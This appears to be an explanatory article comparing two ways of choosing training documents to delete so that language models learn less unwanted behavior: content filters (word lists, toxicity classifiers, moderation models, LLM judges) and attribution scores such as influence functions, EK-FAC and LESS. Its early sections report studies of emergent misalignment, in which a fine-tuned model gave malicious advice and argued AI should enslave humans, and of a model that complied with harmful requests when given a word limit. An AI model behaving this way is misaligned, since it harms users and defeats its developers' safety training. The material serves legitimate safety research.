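# Removing training documents by attribution score or by classifier and keyword filter to suppress unwanted model behaviors

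## Two ways to choose which training documents to delete

Training-data filtering means deleting documents from a language model's training data so that the model does not learn an unwanted behavior, such as using abusive language, helping with dangerous requests, or something as mild as telling every distressed user that their feelings are valid. A document is one item of training data, such as a web page, a chat exchange, or a preference pair (two replies to the same prompt, with a label showing which is better). The developer identifies the suspect documents, which is the hardest part, then deletes them and trains the model again.

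Developers can choose documents with a content filter, which selects them based on their text, using a list of banned words, a classifier or another language model. They can also use attribution scores, which estimate how much each document pushes a particular model towards the unwanted behavior. The two methods often select different documents.

### Where a behavior comes from

A language model is trained in stages, each with different kinds of documents. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes these stages for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI (AI2). In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, scientific papers and other text. In midtraining, it trains on 100 billion tokens weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering. It then trains on long documents.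 After these stages, the model can continue a text but is a poor assistant.

Post-training improves the model. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on AI2's previous model family, divides it into three phases. In the first, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example exchanges. The SFT mix for the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models contains 939,104 prompts. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) reruns the recipe and counts only the assistant's side of each exchange towards the loss. The second phase is preference training by direct preference optimization (DPO), in which the model is given two replies to the same prompt and learns to favor the accepted one over the rejected one. The third is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and a program rewards the ones it can verify.

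Unwanted behavior can enter at any of these stages. In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on a billion tokens of web text, without fine-tuning. A 160-million-parameter model produced at least one toxic completion in 25 tries for 56% of test prompts.

Supervised fine-tuning on narrowly harmful data, such as insecure code or bad medical advice, can make a model misbehave broadly. This effect is called emergent misalignment, and Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe it as unexpected in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) report that GPT-4o learned to write insecure code without warning the user. In conversations unrelated to code, it then gave malicious advice and argued that AI should enslave humans.

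*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a case in which preference training caused an unwanted behavior. After SFT, OLMo 2 7B refused a certain kind of harmful request. After DPO, it often complied if the request included a formatting instruction, such as a 50-word limit. Nobody had introduced this behavior deliberately. It came from the model's ordinary preference dataset of 378,000 pairs, some of which marked the compliant reply as better.

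The training stage the documents come from also determines how much compute retraining takes. On a cluster of 1,024 H100 chips, Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter thinking model took about 47 days for pretraining, midtraining and training on long documents, and about 9 more for post-training. Anyone who deletes pretraining documents has to redo all of it. Experiments on pretraining data therefore tend to use small models and small corpora, while researchers working with 7-billion-parameter models mostly delete fine-tuning or preference data. Researchers often use AI2's models because the institute publishes its training data, and they need access to the data to delete documents from it.

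### What a document contains and what it does

A developer using a content filter asks whether a document contains bad material, while one using an attribution score asks whether the model would behave better without that document. The two questions can have different answers. For example, suppose a developer has a corpus of four documents and wants a model that is neither abusive nor willing to help with dangerous requests.

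A keyword filter would flag a newspaper report that quotes the slurs shouted at a racist march. But the report quotes the slurs in disapproving prose, so a model may learn from it mostly how journalists write about racism. Context can greatly affect what a model learns. When Betley and colleagues gave their insecure code a benign motive, such as a lesson in computer security, fine-tuning on it no longer produced emergent misalignment.

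A keyword list lets through a forum post that mocks an ethnic group through jokes and insinuation without using a banned word. Coalson and colleagues argue that keyword lists and similar heuristics often miss such subtle, context-dependent toxicity, and a model can still learn to express contempt from it.

A classifier built for abusive language has little to detect in a polite answer to a dangerous request. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for attribution methods, includes an example in which a user asks how to make people believe that the Rwandan genocide never happened, and the assistant responds with a numbered plan for a disinformation campaign. The reply contains no insults or obscenity, but training on it teaches the model to comply with such requests.

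A capable language model, given the whole exchange and clear instructions, could recognize quotation, insinuation and compliance, and so judge all of these documents correctly. The remaining document is harder to judge. Its text is plainly harmful, but the model being trained learns little from it, perhaps because it already predicts such text well or because hundreds of other documents teach the same thing. Careful reading cannot reveal this, because it depends on the model being trained and the rest of the corpus.

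In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of wrong career advice, and about 45% of the resulting model's answers to test questions were misaligned. They then repeated the training with different fifths of the examples deleted. Deleting a random fifth barely changed the rate. Deleting the fifth that an attribution score ranked most influential lowered it to about 40%. Deleting the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%, presumably because the remaining advice was more potent on average. WildGuard, a moderation classifier, rated every example harmful, and deleting the fifth it rated most harmful made no significant difference.

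A model trained only on the low-influence examples still became misaligned, though less so. Influence also depended partly on the model being trained. When Paulo and colleagues scored the same advice with models from the Qwen and Llama families, some of the rankings correlated negatively. They found no trait that explained the rankings. Influential examples tended to be more overconfident and more clearly wrong, but choosing documents by those traits worked less well than choosing them by score.

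### Judging a deletion by training again

An attribution score estimates a document's effect on the model. The best-known kind, the influence function, estimates what would happen if one document's weight in training changed slightly, whereas a developer deletes hundreds or thousands of documents outright. The direct check is to remove the document and train again. *Importance of training data points* (Rohit and Laird, 2024) describes this method, leave-one-out retraining, as the standard measure of a single document's impact. One training run per document is infeasible for a language model, so researchers instead run retraining experiments, in which they delete the selected documents as a batch, train again from the same starting point and measure the behavior. Goodfire, for instance, started from the copy of OLMo 2 7B saved after SFT and repeated DPO on the remaining pairs.

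Content filters need the same check, because a filter can be very good at finding unsafe documents and still miss the ones whose deletion would most improve the model's behavior. Jiao and colleagues mixed fewer than 100 unsafe exchanges into 10,000 benign ones and compared WildGuard, a content filter, with LESS, an attribution score based on comparing gradients. WildGuard ranked the unsafe exchanges higher, with an average area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC, where 1 is a perfect ranking) of 0.83, against 0.70 for LESS on Llama 3.2 1B. But when they deleted each method's top 30 documents and retrained, the models gave a smaller share of fully unsafe answers after deletion by LESS in all nine pairings of model and dataset, though in some by only two or three percentage points. For Llama 3.2 1B with prompts from the ToxicChat dataset, that share was 17.3% with all the data, still 17.3%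 after deletion by WildGuard, and 10.0% after deletion by LESS.

Paulo and colleagues saw a similar result on a mixture of half good and half bad advice. WildGuard separated the two with an AUC (the chance that a random bad document ranks above a random good one) of 0.9998. EK-FAC, a version of the influence function that takes less compute, scored 0.917, but deleting documents by EK-FAC score changed the misalignment rate at least as much as deleting them by WildGuard score.

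A single retrained model is weak evidence of a deletion's effect, because training on the same data in a different order produces a somewhat different model. Paulo and colleagues trained 12 models for each deletion, one for each combination of four random initializations and three data orderings.

The unwanted behavior may fall even if the deleted documents were poorly chosen, because deletion also reduces the amount of training on harmful material. To measure this effect, researchers use a random-removal baseline, in which they delete the same number of documents at random, retrain, and compare. In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee (2026) mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 benign chats, and the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 18.7% of the time. Deleting 6,000 documents by EK-FAC score lowered the rate to 12.2%, but deleting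 6,000 at random lowered it to 13.9%, so most of the reduction came from halving the dataset.

Randomly deleting a fifth of the data did almost nothing in the career-advice experiment, so the random-deletion baseline from one study can't be applied to another. Some researchers also hold the amount of training constant. Coalson and colleagues substituted clean text for the documents that their word list and toxicity classifier removed. Paulo and colleagues repeated some of the remaining examples to make up the lost training steps, which changed almost nothing.

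Comparisons between methods need equal deletion budgets, meaning the same number or share of documents removed. A method that deletes 30% of a corpus will probably reduce the behavior more than one that deletes 3%, even if it is no better at choosing documents. It is easy to compare unequal budgets by mistake because a word list removes every document that matches, while an attribution score only ranks documents and the developer has to decide how many to delete. Which method works best can also change with the budget. At the smallest budget Goodfire tried, a language-model judge and a gradient-based score both outperformed its own method, but its method did better than both once the budget reached 30,000 pairs.

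Finding labelled bad documents and lowering the behavior are thus separate results, and a study can measure either one alone. Deletion also removes useful text along with the harmful, and the resulting fall in fluency, task performance or coverage is the collateral loss. This has to be measured separately, because a badly damaged model might still score very well on a toxicity test. Coalson and colleagues deleted the half of their web corpus that a standard influence function ranked highest for toxicity, then retrained the 160-million-parameter model from scratch. Toxicity fell by 33%, but perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, worsened by 21%, and accuracy at guessing the last word of a passage dropped by 13%. Deleting any half of the corpus would presumably have caused some of that loss, so the random-removal baseline is useful here too.

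Goodfire tested its retrained models on mathematics and instruction following. It also tested whether they had begun to refuse harmless requests, which is a risk when the deleted documents are examples of compliance. Deleting the selected pairs did not worsen results on any of the three tests.

### Where probes and judges belong

Researchers disagree about whether two popular tools, language-model judges and probes, count as attribution methods. A language-model judge reads each document and scores it against a written rubric. A probe is a direction in the model's internal activations that represents the behavior, and a document scores high if its activations point that way. Rosser and Lee list both under training data attribution, and Goodfire calls its probe an attribution method. But Jiao and colleagues class representation similarity, a close relative of the probe, as a "non-attribution"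 baseline because it does not estimate a training document's impact on the model.

The confusion can arise when a judge has to assess a document's effect on training from its text alone, as in Rosser and Lee's experiments. They prompted the judge to ignore the document's topic and look for patterns of response that might indirectly reinforce the behavior, but it had no access to the model in training. Probe scores have a better claim to measuring effect. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) derive simple probe scores from a form of influence function by dropping its computationally demanding terms, though they concede that these scores ignore what would happen if the document were actually removed.

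One workable way to separate the two methods is by whether the score depends on the model's internals. A judge is a content filter, whatever its rubric, because it uses only the text. A probe scores documents from the model's activations, so its output is a kind of attribution score, though an approximate one that takes little compute.

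## How keyword lists and classifiers choose documents

A content filter needs a unit of text to judge, a way to score it, and a rule for handling text that scores badly. Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024) divide filtering this way in the software they wrote for *Dolma*, AI2's open corpus of three trillion tokens. The scoring method can range from a list of banned words to a language model with written instructions. The unit and the rule can affect what gets removed as much as the scoring method does.

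### Word lists

The simplest filter deletes every document that contains a listed word. The best-known example is C4, a corpus of English web pages. Its builders took the April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and removed every page that contained an entry from the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words", originally compiled to keep such words out of a search engine's autocomplete. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared C4 with a version made without the list. The list had removed about 8% of the documents (from 395 million to 365 million) but 21% of the tokens (from 198 billion to 156 billion). The deleted pages were on average more than three times as long as the surviving ones, probably because a long page has more chances to contain a listed word.

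A keyword match gives little information about how the writer used the word. *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration* (2021) includes a table of sentences containing words that often appear on keyword lists. A word list treats the example in which the writer wishes sexual violence on people awaiting trial the same as the one in which the writer feels an urge to swear after a couple of weeks with the in-laws.

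Keyword lists also miss a lot. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) searched the finished C4 with a different list and found toxic language in only 0.01% of documents, as expected, since C4 had already been filtered by keyword. A classifier found it in 5.75%. The classifier counted a document as toxic if it labeled even one sentence toxic, which probably inflates the figure, but some of the gap may come from toxic language too subtle for a list to catch.

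Developers can also build a list for one topic, as O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did in *Deep Ignorance* to keep knowledge relevant to biological weapons out of a model. They used a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, to extract technical terms from 15,231 scientific papers on the subject and then check that each term was relevant to biological risk. They kept 6,178 terms and counted a document as a match if it contained at least two of them. On test data, the list flagged 98% of the documents it was supposed to find (its recall), but only 44% to 58% of the documents it flagged belonged to the target topic (its precision), depending on the test set.

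### Toxicity classifiers

A toxicity classifier learns from labelled examples and gives each text a score, usually between 0 and 1. FastText, one of the classifiers that need the least computing, averages the vectors for a passage's words and applies a linear classifier to the result. Soldaini and colleagues trained two fastText models, one for hate and one for obscenity, on forum comments that annotators had tagged as threats, insults, obscenities and so on. They ran both on every sentence of Dolma's web pages. Filtering of this kind takes little computing. Their software processed a terabyte of text in 122 CPU hours when replicating the C4 recipe, and at that rate one large server could process Dolma's 200 terabytes of raw files in about five days.

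A classifier's training examples determine what it finds. Soldaini and colleagues call their obscenity model an "NSFW" (not safe for work) detector, but it was trained on abusive comments, so it catches toxic remarks that mention sex but not sexual content in general.

Detoxify, a small language model trained to classify toxic comments, can take word order and context into account more than a keyword list can. *DataComp* (2023) applied it to image captions and discarded any caption that scored above 0.1 in any category. Detoxify performed poorly on innuendo, acronyms and multilingual text. Some obscene captions still got through, but a lower threshold would have discarded many more harmless ones.

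Perspective API, a free online service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, was for years the standard toxicity classifier. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) reviews 241 papers that used or studied it, including 29 that used it to filter training data for language models. Perspective scores each text in isolation, without information about who is addressing whom. It also processes only the first 501 characters, a limit missing from its published documentation, so a developer who submits whole web pages gets scores for little more than their opening paragraphs.

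Jigsaw also retrained Perspective without version numbers. When researchers rescored a standard set of test prompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed from non-toxic to toxic, a net fall of 49% in the number labelled toxic. The same filtering procedure could therefore delete very different amounts of text in different years. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective will stop after December 31, 2026, and nobody will then be able to rerun those procedures.

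Hartmann and colleagues also object that researchers have used Perspective both to filter a corpus and to grade the model trained on it. Hateful text that Perspective misses stays in the corpus, and if the model learns to produce similar text, Perspective misses that too.

### Moderation models and language-model judges

Moderation models are language models fine-tuned to classify conversations. One example is Meta's Llama Guard (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023). Its prompt contains a list of forbidden categories, a conversation, and an instruction to assess either the user or the assistant. The model answers "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, lists the violated categories. Because each verdict is a single token, a developer can use the probability of "unsafe" as the first token to rank a whole dataset.

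The categories are part of the prompt, so a developer can change them without retraining the model. Inan and colleagues trained the model to follow such changes by taking some unsafe training examples, removing the violated categories from the prompt and relabelling the examples as safe.

WildGuard labels three things separately: whether the user's request is harmful, whether the reply is harmful, and whether the reply is a refusal. Rao, Han and colleagues (2024), in *WildGuard*, explain the need for the third label with the example of a user who asks how to kill a Python process (a running program). A correct answer is harmless, but so is a reply that mistakes the question for one about violence and refuses, so a harm label can't distinguish them. A developer who deletes every exchange with a harmful prompt would also delete those in which the assistant refuses a dangerous request, which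 help teach a model to refuse.

Even people disagree about some of these labels. Three annotators labelled each of Rao and colleagues' test conversations, and their agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect, was 0.72 for refusals but only 0.55 for harmful prompts and 0.50 for harmful replies. This disagreement limits how precisely anyone can measure a moderation model's accuracy.

A language model can judge documents using only a rubric, with no special training. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) wrote a rubric that runs from 0 for safe text to 5 for overtly harmful text. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) uses this rubric with Qwen 3 8B to score every document in a training set. A page with minor bad language gets a 1, moderately harmful content that may disturb readers gets a 3, and instructions for illegal acts get a 5. The judge assigns the highest level that applies,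 without adding up points, and gives a short reason such as "illegal activity". Maini and colleagues report that asking for a reason also improves the scores.

Running a judge on every page of a web corpus takes a lot of computation, so developers often have it label a sample and then train a small classifier to imitate it. For the small Hindi language model described in *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026), the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 rated 320,000 documents for toxicity on a five-level scale, and a much smaller model trained on those ratings filtered the full corpus. Maini and colleagues instead scored documents with both a 7-billion-parameter judge and a small classifier and used the higher score, because they preferred false alarms to missed documents.

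### Thresholds and rare documents

When a filter gives a score instead of a yes or no, the developer has to choose the score at which deletion starts. Soldaini and colleagues tried two thresholds for their classifiers. A threshold of 0.4 removed 5.5% to 7.3% of the text, and 0.0004 removed 29.1% to 34.9%. Small test models generally did better with the lower threshold, but the researchers kept the higher one because stricter filtering would have left them short of text. The threshold in effect sets how much text is deleted, and the number itself means little. O'Brien and colleagues chose 0.0105 for their classifier, which removed about 5% of the documents in the last phase of pretraining.

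Filters also differ in how much text they delete. C4's builders deleted the whole page for one bad word, while Soldaini and colleagues deleted only the offending sentence. Deleting sentences saves the rest of the page but can leave text that no longer makes sense. It hardly works for chat exchanges, because the model would be trained on replies with missing sentences. Deleting a whole document because of one sentence makes long documents more likely to be removed. If a classifier wrongly flags one harmless sentence in a thousand, and its errors are independent, a harmless page of 500 sentences has a 39% chance of deletion.

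False alarms become a bigger problem when harmful documents are rare. Suppose that 0.5% of a corpus of 1,000,000 documents is harmful, and that a filter flags 95% of the harmful documents (its recall) and 2% of the harmless ones (its false-positive rate). It flags 4,750 of the 5,000 harmful documents and 19,900 of the 995,000 harmless ones. Its precision, the share of the 24,650 flagged documents that are harmful, is only 19%. On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless documents, the same filter would have a precision of 98%.

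Published accuracy figures don't carry over to a web corpus. Jigsaw normalized Perspective's scores on a balanced set of toxic and non-toxic comments, so a score of 0.9 doesn't mean that nine out of ten web pages with that score are toxic. In O'Brien and colleagues' tests, more than a third of the documents were about the target topic, and many of the others were ordinary biology papers, which are harder to distinguish from the target topic than most web pages are.

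A second, more careful filter can clear many of the documents that the first one wrongly flagged. In the example above, if it cleared 90% of those documents and kept 95% of the harmful ones flagged, precision would rise from 19% to 69%. O'Brien and colleagues built a two-stage filter of this kind. Their word list cleared more than 90% of all documents, and the rest went to ModernBERT, a small language model they had fine-tuned as a classifier. It read long documents in chunks and flagged the whole document if any chunk passed the threshold. In the last phase of pretraining, the word list alone would have removed 9.4% of the documents, and the classifier reduced that to 5.0%. Building and running the whole system for both phases of pretraining took 0.83% as much computing as training the model.

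*CuraWeb* (2026) describes a similar sequence for general web data, with rules applied first and then a model that scores each document on writing, coherence, completeness and safety. Documents that score low on any of the four are deleted, and this second stage shrank the corpus from 34.2 billion documents to 23.2 billion.

### Whose text disappears

A filter's mistakes fall more heavily on some kinds of text than others. Losing the 19,900 harmless documents in the example can therefore do more damage than losing a random 2% of the corpus, which would do little. Dodge and colleagues grouped a sample of 100,000 pages that the C4 word list had removed and found that only 31% were in largely sexual clusters. Other clusters covered science, medicine, law and politics. Among identity terms, words for sexual orientations were the most likely to be filtered out. When the researchers read 50 of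 the removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", they found that many were inoffensive.

The list also removed pages in some dialects far more often than others. Dodge and colleagues used a model trained on 60 million located tweets to estimate the dialect of each page. The list removed 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in white-aligned English. These estimates are rough for web pages, but that alone is unlikely to explain a sevenfold difference. Dodge and colleagues recommend against using word lists to filter web text.

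Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, extended this work to other filters. They surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found that recent ones tend to describe their filtering only in general terms. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) likewise mentions automated removal of NSFW content and personal data in its section on safety filtering but names no classifier or threshold.

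They then ran seven filters on five samples of Common Crawl, each with about 103,000 English documents. In each sample, they matched people's names to entries in Wikidata, an open database, to find each person's gender and origin. This gave about 128,000 mentions per sample. They use "post-colonial" for people from formerly colonized countries and for minorities such as African Americans. The table shows the share of mentions that each filter removed.

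| Filter | Western women | Western men | Post-colonial women | Post-colonial men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 word list | 4.2% | 2.3% | 3.0% | 1.6% |
| Hatebase word list | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Perspective API | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| fastText (Dolma) | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| profanity-check | 0.89% | 0.21% | 0.52% | 0.22% |
| Quality filter (Wikipedia) | 12.7% | 15.1% | 11.2% | 17.2% |
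| Quality filter (OpenWebText) | 33.1% | 44.6% | 33.4% | 42.6% |

Hatebase is a list of hate-speech terms, and profanity-check is a small classifier. With all five filters for harmful language, one of the two groups of women lost the largest share, though for Perspective the difference is tiny. Some of this follows from the filters' purpose, since the occupation they removed most often among Western women was pornographic actor. The losses in the real C4 were probably larger than the table suggests, because Stranisci and Hardmeier counted only mentions in flagged sentences, while C4's builders deleted the whole page.

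The filters also differ in what they flag as harmful. The most common matches on the C4 list were mostly words about sex, while Hatebase's included "slave", "blacks" and the phrase "married to". Among the classifiers, Perspective flagged 459 sentences, profanity-check 2,155 and fastText 2,649. Profanity-check flagged 90% of the sentences Perspective flagged, but only 35.8% of those fastText flagged. Part of the difference comes from the thresholds. Stranisci and Hardmeier counted a sentence as toxic for Perspective and profanity-check only if it scored 0.8 or more, so the classifiers are not compared at equal deletion budgets. But even profanity-check and fastText, which flagged similar numbers of sentences, mostly flagged different ones.

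The two quality filters delete pages that differ too much from a trusted source. One uses Wikipedia, and the other uses OpenWebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Neither filter targets harmful language, and both removed less of it than deleting the same amount of text at random would have. The Wikipedia filter kept 85% of all sentences and over 90% of those that the other filters had flagged as harmful. The OpenWebText filter kept 55% of all sentences and 69% of the flagged ones.

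These figures cover only people with Wikidata entries, who are disproportionately Western and male. Stranisci and Hardmeier did not train models on the filtered text, so their study does not measure how much the filtering changes a model.

### Strengths and limits

Content filters are attractive mainly because they work before any model exists. An attribution score needs at least a partly trained model, while a developer can run a word list on raw web pages before pretraining. A corpus also needs scoring only once, however many models train on it. Most filters are easy to inspect as well. Anyone can read a word list and remove "married to", and each of a judge's scores comes with a reason. Perspective is an exception, because outsiders could measure its biases but had too little information about its training data to explain them.

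Most ready-made classifiers have fixed categories. Perspective has no category for self-harm, as Inan and colleagues point out. No standard tool has one for a model that complies with harmful requests when the user sets a word limit. A developer can write a new rubric for a judge, but must first work out what the documents that cause the behavior look like.

Classifiers still misjudge some text whose meaning depends on context. Hartmann and colleagues cite studies in which Perspective labelled replies that oppose hate speech as hateful and missed hate that depends on background knowledge. Some useful text is also hard to separate from harmful text. Maini and colleagues describe a web page showing a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Minnesota. Deleting the page would remove historical information, so they had a language model rewrite it as a conversation in which a parent explains the picture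 to a child.

A better judge could fix many of these errors, but it would still give a document the same score no matter which model trains on it, even though the document's influence depends partly on the model.

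## How attribution methods score documents

An attribution score estimates how an unwanted behavior would change if a training document counted slightly more or less in training. The developer computes a score for each document using the trained model and some examples of the behavior. The full calculation takes too much computation for a language model, so every practical method omits part of it.

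### The influence function

Statisticians developed influence functions in the 1970s. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) applied them to language models with up to 52 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

Suppose a model with parameters θ is trained on a corpus of N documents. Its loss on document z, L(z, θ), is high when it predicts the document's text badly. The goal of training is to find the parameters θ₀ that minimize J(θ), the average loss over the corpus.

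If one document z gets a small extra weight ε, training minimizes J(θ) + ε L(z, θ), and the best parameters, θ(ε), depend on ε. Setting ε to 1/N adds a second copy of the document, and setting it to −1/N deletes it.

At the minimum, the gradient (the list of slopes, one for each parameter) is zero:

∇J(θ(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0

Differentiating this with respect to ε, and then setting ε to zero, gives the rate θ′(0) at which the best parameters move:

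H θ′(0) + ∇L(z, θ₀) = 0, so θ′(0) = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ₀)

Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. It describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction.

The last ingredient is a number f(θ) that measures the behavior, such as the log-probability that the model gives a particular harmful reply. By the chain rule, f changes at the rate

∇f(θ₀) · θ′(0) = −∇f(θ₀) · H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ₀)

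The influence of document z on f is b · H⁻¹g, where b = ∇f(θ₀) is the direction in which the behavior increases fastest and g = −∇L(z, θ₀) is the direction in which training on the document pushes the parameters. A positive score means the document promotes the behavior, and deleting it should lower f by about the score divided by N.

The Hessian can change which of two documents scores higher, even in a model with two parameters. Suppose b = (1, 1), so both parameters matter equally to the behavior, and the loss curves four times as sharply along the first parameter as along the second, so H has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Document A has g = (2, 0) and document B has g = (0, 1). Without the Hessian, A would score 2 and B would score 1. Multiplying by H⁻¹ divides the first coordinate by 4, so A scores 0.5 and B still scores 1. A has the larger g, but changing the first parameter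 quickly raises the loss on the rest of the corpus, so A shifts the best parameters less than B does.

### Approximating the curvature

A model with a billion parameters has a Hessian with 10¹⁸ entries, far too many to store or invert. One shortcut is to compute H⁻¹b first and then take its dot product with each document's gradient, so that the step requiring the most compute runs once per behavior instead of once per document. LiSSA, the older method for computing H⁻¹b, still often takes thousands of iterations, each requiring at least as much compute as a gradient, and must be rerun for every new behavior.

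EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) replaces the Hessian with a matrix that is easy to invert and works for any behavior. It treats the model's layers as independent, so the matrix has one block per layer. Within a layer, the gradient of the weights is a product of the layer's inputs and the gradient at its outputs. If these two vary independently, the block factors into a small matrix for the inputs and another for the outputs, and only those two need to be inverted. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the full block would have about 280 trillion entries, while each small matrix has about 17 million.

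The inputs and output gradients aren't really independent, so EK-FAC corrects for this by keeping the directions (eigenvectors) given by the two small matrices but measuring the curvature along each direction again from sampled gradients. For a layer with equal numbers of inputs and outputs, this takes about three times as much memory as the layer's weights. Grosse and colleagues left out the attention layers and computed influence only through the feed-forward layers, which hold most of the parameters.

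Another problem is that the derivation assumes training has reached a single best set of parameters. Developers stop training language models before that point, and many sets of parameters may fit the data equally well. The Hessian may then have no inverse, or the loss may curve downwards in some directions. Researchers therefore substitute the Gauss-Newton Hessian, which treats the model's outputs as a linear function of its parameters and never has downward curvature. They also add a small constant, the damping term, to its diagonal so that it always has an inverse.

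These repairs change what the score estimates. According to Grosse and colleagues, *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) found that most of the error in influence functions came from the failed assumptions, and that the repaired formula instead describes a small adjustment to the finished model. The adjustment gives one document more or less weight, with penalties for changing the model's outputs on the training data or moving its parameters far. The repaired formula gives the exact influence for this adjustment, as *Steering by Influence* (2026) points out. But deleting a document and retraining from an earlier starting point is a different change, and it may produce a model that the formula can't predict.

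Grosse and colleagues tested EK-FAC against this small adjustment because retraining would have taken too much compute. On an 810-million-parameter language model, EK-FAC's estimates were about as accurate as LiSSA's and much faster to compute for several behaviors at once. They were also more accurate than plain dot products of gradients. The text that EK-FAC ranked highest clearly shared words with the query, while the text ranked highest by dot product had no noticeable connection to it.

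### Gradient similarity and LESS

Dropping the curvature leaves b · g, the gradient dot product. This score can also be justified without assuming that training has reached an optimum. One step of ordinary gradient descent on a document, with learning rate η, moves the parameters by ηg and so changes f by about η b · g. Adding up these changes over every step that uses the document estimates how much it moved the model towards the behavior during training. The sum doesn't account for how the effects of other documents would have changed if this one had been missing.

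Dot products also favor short documents. In fine-tuning, a document's gradient is usually the average of its tokens' gradients, which tends to be smaller for longer replies, probably because the tokens' gradients partly cancel. Cosine similarity avoids this by dividing the dot product by the magnitudes of both gradients. In the two-parameter example, A and B then both score 0.71. But a document that the model already predicts almost perfectly has a tiny gradient and would change the model little, and cosine similarity can score it as high as a document with a large gradient in the same direction.

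Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024) developed a cosine score in *LESS* to select useful training data. Given a few examples of a task, they ranked about 270,000 instruction-tuning examples and trained on the top 5%, which often gave better results than training on all of them. To use LESS as a filter instead, a developer supplies examples of an unwanted behavior and deletes the highest-ranked training examples.

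LESS first trains the model on a random 5% of the data for four passes and saves a copy after each pass. This run uses LoRA, which freezes the model and trains small added matrices with less than 2% as many parameters. At each saved copy, LESS computes the step that each document would cause under Adam, the usual optimizer for language models. Adam rescales each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients, so the plain gradient can point in a different direction from the actual step. A random projection then compresses each step to 8,192 numbers while roughly preserving dot products. The score is the cosine similarity between this compressed step and the gradient of the example behavior, weighted by the learning rate and summed over the saved copies. The developer can store the compressed steps and reuse them for other behaviors.

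It is unclear how much ignoring curvature hurts attribution. Paulo and colleagues found that EK-FAC predicted the effects of deleting bad advice only slightly better than gradient cosine similarity did. In Jiao and colleagues' detection tests, cosine similarity did better than both the plain dot product and EK-FAC. But cosine similarity corrects for gradient size and the other two scores didn't, so the result may reflect that correction more than the effect of curvature.

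### Choosing the query set

All these scores depend on f, the measure of the behavior. Kowal and colleagues argue that a single harmful reply is a poor choice for f, because the highest-scoring documents may merely share its wording. Researchers therefore average the gradients over a query set, a collection of examples of the behavior. Since the score is linear in b, scoring a document against the average gradient gives the same result as scoring it against each example and averaging the scores, so 10,000 examples need only one pass through the corpus.

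Coalson and colleagues first tried their model's own completions as queries, but too few were toxic, and the toxic ones lacked variety. They instead used prompts and completions from the RealToxicityPrompts benchmark that a toxicity classifier flagged as toxic.

An average toxic gradient also contains much that is unrelated to toxicity. Any document that helps the model write fluent English also makes toxic English sentences more likely. Coalson and colleagues found that documents with high scores were often full of punctuation and words like "the". They therefore computed a second average gradient from harmless completions and subtracted it from the toxic one, which largely canceled out what the two had in common.

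Paulo and colleagues used a model as a judge to get a similar contrast. They asked their misaligned model 44 questions, sampled ten answers to each, and had Qwen 3 32B rate how aligned each answer was on a scale from 0 to 9. They then weighted each answer's gradient by its rating minus the average rating for that question. If one answer to a question scored 1, another scored 9 and the average was 5, their weights would be −4 and +4. Features the answers share, such as being written in English or giving advice, then mostly cancel, leaving a direction that separates good answers from bad ones. A query set made from half the questions worked about as well as one made from all of them.

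The source of the query examples can also matter a great deal. Jiao and colleagues used LESS to score documents for Pythia 1B, with 30 held-out exchanges from JailbreakBench, a dataset of harmful requests, as the query set. LESS found the unsafe training documents perfectly, with an AUPRC of 1.00. When they replaced the dataset's replies with unsafe replies written by the model itself, the AUPRC fell to 0.002, below the roughly 0.007 expected from a random ranking. Paulo and colleagues, however, got useful scores using their own model's answers. The contrast between good and bad answers may have helped, though their model was also much larger.

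#### Scoring single tokens

A long web page may contain only one toxic sentence, and the rest of the page can obscure its effect on the total score. The loss on a document is a sum over its tokens, so its gradient and influence score are too. Coalson and colleagues therefore scored each token separately. They counted a token as toxic if it scored in the top 1% of the corpus, and ranked documents by both the number of such tokens and their total score. They then selected toxic tokens from the highest-ranked documents, and their immediate neighbors, up to 2% of the corpus.

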